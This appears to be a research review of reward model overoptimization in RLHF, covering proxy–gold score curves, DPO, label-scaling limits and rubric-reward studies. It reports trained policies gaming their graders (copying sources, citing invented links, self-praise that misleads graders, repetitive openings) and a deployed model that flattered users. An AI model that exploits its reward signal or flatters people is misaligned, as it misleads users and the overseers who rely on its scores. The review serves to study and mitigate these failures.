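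*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* proposes a remedy that uses no new labels. It retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting model was. If one response is now twice as likely and the other three times as likely, the pair gets six times its original weight.

The researchers first tried this on a toy problem, in which the policy picks a point on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. Throughout training, they compared the reward model with the true reward on pairs drawn from the current policy. Agreement fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then dropped. Retraining with the weights made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible. The experiment measured agreement directly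 over training, but it didn't involve language or people.

The language-model experiments are weaker evidence for the explanation. On the Reddit summaries, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs and judged by a larger reward model instead of people. But the researchers also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the starting one. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without correcting the reward model.

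The correction was also very mild. Raw weights for long texts vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. Two pairs whose raw weights differed by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ would then differ by at most about 10%. The results show that the procedure helps, but not how much of the original problem was covariate shift.

### Four rounds with simulated labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, so they could measure the gap between its scores and the trained grader's in every round. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of its graders had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labeled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new grader, and trained a policy against that grader for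 6,000 steps.

The gap between the grader's average score and the gold model's narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200, but in later rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores and found a problem that the averages had hidden. The difference between the distributions grew again at high KL in every round, though fastest in the first.

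Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round this meant training on about four times as much data, so the advantage could come from quantity alone. Fresh labels did help with the amount of data held constant, at least in this simulation, because policies still improved over the first round when the grader learned only from the latest comparisons.

The policy's starting point also mattered. The most reliable method was to return to the original model each round and train a new policy against the improved grader. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A better grader may therefore not correct a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one. Bai and colleagues also trained a new policy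 each time, while Ziegler and colleagues kept training the same one.

The simulation can show that repeated labeling brings a grader closer to its labeler, but real labelers may not want what the experts want.

### When labelers and experts disagree

Ziegler and colleagues collected human labels during training, and their summarisers learned mainly to copy. Those trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. They liked summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences even more.

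The advantage of copying was accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the researchers wanted summaries in the model's own words. They had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying. They suspect that some labelers saved time by mainly checking whether a summary was copied.

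A hint of this had appeared in the agreement rates on the starting model's responses. Each rate is the chance that two people choose the same response out of four, so random guessing would give 25%.

| Who is compared | Cheerful style | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two labelers | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |

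If labelers had the same standard as the researchers and were only less consistent, a labeler should agree with a researcher more often than with another labeler. This holds for the style task but is reversed for summaries, which suggests that the labelers shared a standard of their own there, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Collecting labels during training cannot correct this kind of difference, because each retraining brings the reward model closer to the labelers and may lower its agreement with experts.

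Labels went into training so quickly that the reward model might already have trained on some of a poor worker's labels by the time the labeling company identified that worker. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be better to collect labels in large batches and freeze the reward model between batches, which leaves time to check the labels.

Bai and colleagues saw a similar difference. Their researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A reward model that predicts these choices well will reward invented links, and collecting more labels from the same people will not prevent this.

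OpenAI met a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, automated evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the model had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

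In this case, users' approval conflicted with experts' impressions. The case provides no agreement rate, because the testers gave a general opinion of the model instead of judging individual responses that the reward signal had also scored.

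## How do proxy and gold scores diverge when a model plays the expert?

People rated only a handful of the policies described so far, too few to show exactly when a grader's scores diverge from people's. Showing this requires gold scores at dozens of points, each precise enough to reveal small changes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization got their gold scores from a model instead of people.

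### The experiment behind the proxy–gold curve

Gao and colleagues established the setup in 2022 that later studies followed. The gold model, which stood in for the expert, had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the labelled pairs for testing and used the rest to train the graders, or proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

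They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the proxy simply picks the best of n responses from the policy. The policy itself never changes, so the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, choosing from 1,000 responses gives a KL of 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10. The other method was reinforcement learning (RL) with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

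One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 responses and a description of a tornado from 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score is:

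best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)

RL: gold = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores 0. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation slows and then reverses the rise.

The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data better than the alternatives they tried, not because a theory predicted them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

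Each peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so:

d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β)

For RL, the slope is α − β log d − β, so:

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd

The gold score returns to zero at d = α/β for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β) for RL. The KL divergence at that point is 4 times its value at the gold score's peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for RL.

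The table shows best-of-n with made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and a proxy score that keeps rising at its initial rate, so it equals αd. Gao and colleagues' proxy scores rose roughly in line with d, although a straight line did not fit them well.

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
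| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The proxy and gold scores diverge long before the gold score falls, and when the gold score peaks, half of the apparent improvement is already false. For RL with α = 1 and β = 0.5, also made-up values, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL is about 7.4 and returns to zero when the KL is about 55.

Gao and colleagues offer separate explanations for the early gap and the later fall. Noise in the proxy is enough to cause a gap. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then:

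expected gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1, because high proxy scores are partly due to noise. But under this formula, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the covariate shift described earlier, in which responses are unlike those the proxy learned from.

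### What moved the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. In the RL runs, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, and β decreased smoothly as the proxies grew. Small changes in β move the peak a lot because its position depends exponentially on β. In the made-up RL example, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

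More labels also gave higher gold scores and a smaller gap, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not help, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons did. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on the test pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whether their accuracy comes from a larger model or more data.

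Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, saw a different pattern in policies that write short stories. The graders were language models that chose the better of two stories, and the gold model was a larger language model. With a 4-billion-parameter grader that reasoned before choosing, the gold rating of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near training step 130. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of training, at roughly step 460. With graders that gave only a verdict, the larger policies did not peak early. Each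 curve comes from a single run and plots ratings against training steps instead of KL, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, the newer results suggest that a grader that is safe for a small policy may not be safe for a large one.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so the gap grew. The penalty only stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending training early would, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and found a similar result. With a single proxy, a penalty large enough to keep the gold score from declining during training also significantly lowered the gold score the policy reached.

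Gao and colleagues also used their RL formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy during training. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh proxy for each, each round covers d/k and the total is:

gold = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This assumes that every new proxy has the same α and β and that the distances add up. It also implies that the policy will overoptimize against each new proxy if it trains against it for long enough. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports this for a proxy trained to predict an expert model's numerical scores. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert model, but within 200 RL steps the policy had overoptimized against it again.

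### Average scores and agreement

All of these published curves show only average scores, so they do not show how often the proxy and the gold model score the same response higher. Agreement rates could have been computed at every step, because both models scored the same responses.

A falling best-of-n curve does show, though, that the proxy ranks some of its highest-scoring responses in the wrong order, because all the candidates come from the same unchanged policy. If responses with higher proxy scores were always at least as good on average, choosing from a larger batch could never lower the gold score.

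Win rates allow a similar inference about pairs from two different checkpoints. Raychev and colleagues rated checkpoints on the Elo scale used in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

In one run, the policy and its grader each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the grader's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold model's rating fell from 803 to 502. The formula predicts that the grader would pick the later checkpoint's story over the earlier one's in about 72% of pairs, and the gold model in about 15%. They could then both pick the later story in at most 15% of pairs and both pick the earlier one in at most 28%, so they would agree on at most 43% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

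That figure is only as reliable as the ratings, and the gold rating moved by 76 points between steps 450 and 460 alone. It also doesn't cover pairs from the same checkpoint, which are the pairs the grader has to judge during training. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct agreement on individual pairs but could not match the two models' verdicts reliably, so they did not use the results.

### Decline without a separate grader

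Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), don't use a separate reward model. DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. The change in a response's log probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant, acts as an implicit reward, so the policy is in effect its own grader.

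In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarisation task. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near its starting point. GPT-4 was the gold judge and compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with the reference summaries.

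For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a loose constraint performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was the least prone to this decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results support the general hump shape but don't favour either formula, which is unsurprising because the two curves are similar and, with 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 points.

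The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. In DPO the policy is also the grader, so a smaller policy means a smaller grader, and Gao and colleagues found that small graders fail sooner. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that policy size matters little when the grader is separate.

A policy can overoptimize even when it trains only on fixed pairs and never has a new response graded. Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain two labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss depends only on how likely A and B are relative to each other, so every policy that makes them equally likely has the same loss, including one that almost always gives C, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible responses, so training leaves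 the probabilities of many more responses similarly unconstrained.

### A limit set by the number of labels

Gao and colleagues had to fit α and β from the optimisation results, and they had no simple rule for how these constants change with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a rule from a simple model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In the model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. The training data consist of M comparisons.

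These comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. In this model the labels give no information about the rest, so the policy can't do better than find the best response among those 2pM. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Separately, a policy that moves a KL divergence of K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower limit applies:

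gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

While K is small, the gain can grow with the square root of KL, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), the labels can't support any further gain, so the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this limit. Together, the two results suggest that doubling the labels adds between 0.35 and 0.69 to the budget. In best-of-n, that means sampling 1.4 to 2 times as many responses.

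The earlier work treated the point where decline begins as something to measure for each proxy, but here it depends on how much a proxy of any size could have learned from the labels. Adding labels raises the ceiling very slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of 37% for 500 times as many labels.

The theory does not predict the fall itself. The ideal proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels. Its scores equal the gold scores on average, so optimising against it leads to a plateau, with no gap between proxy and gold scores. Real proxies do worse because they sometimes give high scores to responses that the labels provide little information about.

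Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score reached, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself.

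Plain log M explained 99.0%, so we can't tell from the smallest proxy which logarithmic form is right. The square root did fit better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The fits also use the peak's height, not its position, so they test the KL budget only indirectly. Choosing among 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL of only 8, and the experiment would have missed any peak beyond that. The researchers did not train any policies, but they got similar results when they reweighted the sampled responses to imitate RL with a KL penalty. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

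### Does the lack of human noise matter?

Unlike human labelers, a gold model like Gao and colleagues' scores a given response the same way every time. Experiments by Dubois and colleagues suggest that this consistency can matter a great deal, because the downturn did not appear when GPT-4 supplied consistent labels. That setup also wrongly rated choosing the best of 1,024 responses far above PPO, whereas people preferred the PPO policy.

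However, a decline can occur without label noise. Gao and colleagues' labels had none, and Coste and colleagues found overoptimization both with clean labels and with a quarter of them reversed. Grader size may explain the difference. Dubois and colleagues' reward model had 7 billion parameters, while Coste and colleagues' main proxies had 44 million and Gao and colleagues' smallest had 3 million. A large grader with consistent labels may not have reached its turning point in a short run.

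Label noise makes the decline worse. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data and combined their scores in ways that guard against one proxy's mistakes. This raised the final best-of-n gold score, compared with a single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gain was evidently larger with noisy labels because there was more decline to prevent.

Random noise has much the same effect as having fewer labels. By a standard result in information theory, a label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries about 19% as much information as a reliable one. Coste and colleagues' 46,000 noisy comparisons would then be equivalent to roughly 8,700 clean ones. Under the logarithmic rule, that would reduce the useful KL budget by at most about 1.7. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with an experiment by Aouad and colleagues in which noise changed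 a third of the labels. The best gold score still grew with the logarithm of the label count, though the fit was slightly looser.

Real labelers also make errors that do not average out, such as preferring longer answers regardless of quality. Randomly flipping labels does not simulate such errors.

### Mistakes shared by the proxy and the gold model

A gold model can also share the grader's mistakes, as in the earlier case of the policy that cited invented rules. To see what this hides, write a response's true quality as H, the error that both models make as s, and the error that only the proxy makes as e. Then:

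gold score = H + s

proxy score = H + s + e

The measured gap between the proxy and gold scores is e, but the proxy overrates the response by s + e. If a policy learns to exploit the shared error s, both scores rise and the gap stays the same.

Shared errors are likely in these experiments because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, and the two models often come from the same family. Gao and colleagues list this correlation as a reason their results might not carry over to real training. Their riddle also shows that the gold model is not an expert. From 30,000 responses, the proxy chose one about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

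Coste and colleagues combined several graders into ensembles, which largely prevented overoptimization as measured by their gold model. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that some forms of reward hacking survived because every grader in the ensemble made similar errors, even when the graders came from separately pretrained models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise argues on theoretical grounds that averaging graders removes independent errors but not shared ones.

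Shared errors and the absence of human noise would both make a synthetic experiment look too favourable. Very small proxies have the opposite effect, because they fail sooner than the graders developers normally use. Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases, so the KL at which the gold score peaks in a synthetic experiment is not a safe limit for real training. The general rise and fall is better supported, since Stiennon and colleagues also saw it when people judged the summaries.

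The story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues show that a policy can earn a high gold rating despite an obvious fault. They trained their gold model to predict which of two human-written stories got more votes on Reddit, and it was right for 79% of new pairs. One policy trained with a verdict-only grader reached its highest gold rating while opening 94% of its stories with the same line. A judge that is given only two stories at a time can't detect this repetition.

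The researchers also had a second model judge some of the same policies. The gold model, which gives a verdict without reasoning, had rated policies trained by verdict-only graders well above those trained by reasoning graders. In the two settings they rechecked, its ratings imply that the verdict-only policies should win about 60 of 80 comparisons, but the second judge gave them 42. The low ends of the ratings' 95% intervals would imply about 50 wins, so the two judges may differ less than this suggests. But they may also share mistakes, because both are Qwen3 models, as are all the graders and policies in the study.

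## What do studies of rubric rewards find when they re-grade checkpoints?

A rubric splits a grade into separate verdicts, so researchers can check a grader criterion by criterion instead of comparing average scores. In 2025 and 2026, several teams checked their graders this way during training, using stronger models as the standard. As training went on, cheap graders credited more and more criteria that the stronger models rejected. In the one study that also trained against a better grader, this kind of error hardly grew. None of these teams had experts grade a series of checkpoints.

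### Two graders and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. In each domain, the researchers trained the model twice, changing only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

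Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts in medicine and 300 in science. The grader and a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with identical instructions. On the starting policy's responses, the strong grader matched the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both domains. The weak grader matched it on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science.

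With the weak grader, the proxy reward rose steeply in both domains, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The panel credits a criterion only if all three members do. In medicine, its score went from 24.6% at the start to 37.9% at step 250 and 36.0% at step 450. In science, it went from 30.2% to 35.7% and then 35.3%. The late declines were slight, unlike the steep falls in some synthetic experiments. With the strong grader, the proxy reward and the panel's score stayed close together throughout.

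The panel's scores could go higher than this plateau. When the researchers put the medical rubric in the starting policy's instructions, its answers scored 75.3%, about twice the highest score in the weak-grader run. The policy could already write answers that satisfied the panel, but training against the weak grader did not get it to do so without the rubric in its instructions.

### The exploitation rate

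The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. With the weak grader, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

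The exploitation rate can rise even while agreement falls more slowly. Suppose a rubric has 100 equally weighted criteria. Early in training, the grader newly credits 20 of them and the panel rejects 8 of those, so the exploitation rate is 40%. Later, the grader newly credits 5 and the panel rejects 3, so the rate is 60%. If nothing else changes, agreement falls by 8 percentage points in the first interval and 3 in the second.

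The rate also leaves out criteria that the grader stops crediting and false credits that persist from an earlier checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues publish agreement rates only for the starting policy, so their study does not show how far overall agreement fell.

Some of the rise in the share of new credits that are false could come from the order in which a policy learns. The policy meets the easy criteria first and the remaining ones are harder, so more of the new credits may be false even if the grader is as reliable as before. But the same thing should happen with a strong grader, and the share didn't rise there. The comparison is imperfect because the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving and so had different criteria left. Still, it makes it unlikely that learning order explains the whole rise.

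Results on a separate benchmark, HealthBench, support the same conclusion. HealthBench consists of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a grader nor a panel member, scored the policies' answers to 1,000 of these conversations. The policy with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text gives this loss as 25%, but its table of scores gives 19%.) The policy with the strong grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

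The researchers also tried to find the turning point without any judge. They had each checkpoint write ten responses to a prompt with the rubric in view, then measured how probable the same checkpoint found those responses with and without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average of (log probability without the rubric − log probability with it), per token

The figure is normally negative, and it approaches zero as what the policy writes without seeing the rubric becomes more like what it would write if it could see the rubric. Within each run, the figure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. The timing of the peak is better evidence than the correlation, because any two series that rise and then flatten will correlate highly. The weak grader's own score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to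 stop training earlier.

All of these results come from one training run per setting. The researchers estimated how much the results might vary with a different choice of test prompts, but not across repeated training runs.

### A gold judge on unfamiliar prompts

Yang and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to prompts and criteria not used in training. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the policies answered 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts or a set of research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark. GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers. The science results below cover the 368 questions that did not appear in training.

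In medicine, the 8B policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was about 28% at step 600. The proxy score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. At most about 3 points of that growth came from the fall in the gold score. (The 39.0-point gap given earlier for step 600 compares the shares of positive-weight criteria that each judge marked as met, not the benchmark scores.) In science, the gold score fell much further, dropping 21.5 points after peaking at 67.5% near step 200.

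The table gives the results for all three sizes. The last column comes from runs with rubric dropout, the researchers' proposed remedy, which left out about half of the criteria at each training step.

| Policy and domain | Peak gold score | Gold score, steps 400–600 | Proxy–gold gap, steps 400–600 | Gold score with dropout, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 30.1% |
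| 4B, medicine | 27.9% | 23.2% | 46.9 points | 26.2% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.0 points | 16.3% |
| 8B, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points | 57.4% |
| 4B, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 46.6 points | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 48.1 points | 37.8% |

Adding the gap to the gold score gives the grader's proxy score. Late in medical training, the grader gave the three policies about 69%, 70% and 66%, from largest to smallest, while the gold judge gave them 28%, 23% and 16%. The grader scored the 8B policy only about 3 points above one about a fifth of its size, and it scored the 4B policy highest.

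At step 600, the grader and the gold judge agreed on 56.5% of individual science criteria for the 8B policy, close to the 56.0% given earlier for medicine. If each had passed as many criteria as it did but picked them at random, they would have agreed on 47% in science and 49% in medicine. In both domains, the grader passed about 80% of the criteria that the gold judge rejected.

The published breakdown covers only step 600, but the earlier gap limits how high agreement could have been. Disagreement is always at least as large as the gap, so when the medical gap was 29 points, agreement could have been at most about 71%. This limit is approximate because the benchmark weights its criteria. The grader was already a poor match for the gold judge on these prompts before the gap widened.

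Rubric dropout removes a random set of criteria from the reward at each step, the same set for all 16 responses to a prompt. The idea is that a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is missing. Dropout left peak gold scores about the same but reduced the decline that followed. In the 8B science run, the gold score fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5, and agreement at step 600 was 65.2% instead of 56.5%. In medicine, dropout raised agreement only from 56.0% to 59.0%.

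The medical improvements are small enough that they could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical experiment with dropout twice and got late gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The gain was therefore 3 points in the first run and absent in the second. They ran nearly every other setting only once. A variant that drops similar criteria together did better in most comparisons, but its advantage in the 4B medical case depends on which of the repeated runs is used.

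The two studies support each other less than they might seem to, because both teams are largely from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and both used RubricHub prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader. Much of the decline may be specific to this grader.

### A bias with a known starting point

Another way to study a faulty grader is to create the fault. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

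reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers logged the rubric score separately, so the gap at any step is exactly half the share of responses with the feature. Self-praise has also appeared without anyone planting it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite AdvancedIF, a 2025 project on instruction following, in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers that misled the grader.

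Wang and colleagues trained a 4B policy with each feature on two datasets, one of medical conversations and one of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the reward kept rising while the rubric score fell or levelled off. They dated the onset of this divergence to the first step at which both the gap between reward and rubric score and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed set thresholds. The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, although the policy, judge model and bonus size were the same in every run.

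The best predictor found for when a feature took hold was whether it tended to accompany good answers early in training. This was measured with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, dividing the odds of the feature in successful responses by its odds in the others. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, meaning it was more common in poor answers, and took hold only at steps 478 and 460. Particular words and blessing phrases had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 and took hold between steps 68 and 116. A plausible reason is that when training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces the features that come with them. With only six runs, though, other differences between the features could explain the pattern.

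Stopping training at step 400 would have suggested that the policy was not exploiting the bonus for self-praise on either dataset. The exploitation rate for the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was flat in runs of a similar length, so it too might have risen with more training.

On HealthBench, the medical policy scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1% after training with it. The "clean" rubric score in this study still comes from a single model, so it excludes the added bias but includes any biases the model already had. The experiment therefore shows how a policy learns to exploit a known fault, but not how often real graders have such faults.

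### Where human experts took part

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to write research plans. The grader was a frozen copy of the starting policy. Its advantage over the policy was access to ten criteria that another model had extracted from a published paper on the same problem. It credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort.

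Claude 4 Sonnet graded a model's plans for a separate set of goals as the model trained on machine-learning problems. Claude's scores rose along with the training grader's until about step 120. After that, the training grader's scores kept rising but Claude's did not. On cost and effort, the training grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude rated them as less and less efficient. The researchers used these curves to choose the step-100 checkpoint as their final model.

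Twenty-five machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, then compared plans from the starting policy and the trained policy for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes set aside for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained policy's plan 70% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points. When all three agreed, they chose the trained policy's plan for 31 goals and the starting policy's plan for 2.

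The experts judged plans from step 100, before the divergence began around step 120. Their preference shows that training had helped up to step 100, but because they judged no later plans, it doesn't show whether the stronger model was wrong about what happened afterwards.

There is also reason to doubt that experts would have placed the turning point at step 120. Claude 4 Sonnet, whose grades located the divergence there, agreed with the majority of experts on overall preference in only 50% of comparisons, compared with 75% for GPT-5 and 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, experts found the trained policy's plan more feasible only 36% of the time, which fits Claude's falling scores for cost and effort.

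*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a training grader with experts on the policy's own responses. To filter out criteria on which the grader is inconsistent, the method grades each response five times and drops a criterion if the verdicts appear to differ more because of the grader's inconsistency than because of real differences between responses. The grader was GPT-OSS-120B, and the policies were Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters.

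The paper describes its judges as three human experts but does not give their fields or qualifications. The experts labelled every pairing of a criterion with a response in 100 randomly chosen training examples from each of two benchmarks, HealthBench and PRBench, which consists of finance and law tasks. Two experts labelled each pairing independently, and the third settled disagreements. The paper does not give the total number of pairings. All the examples came from the first pass over the training data, out of 8 passes for HealthBench and 12 for PRBench, so the paper provides a single agreement rate from early in training and does not show how agreement changed over time.

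Without the filter, the grader agreed with the experts on 72.2% of PRBench pairings. On the same task, GPT-6 Astra agreed with them on 81.6% and Claude Opus 5 on 82.9%. These are useful baselines because even these much stronger models disagreed with the experts on more than one pairing in six.

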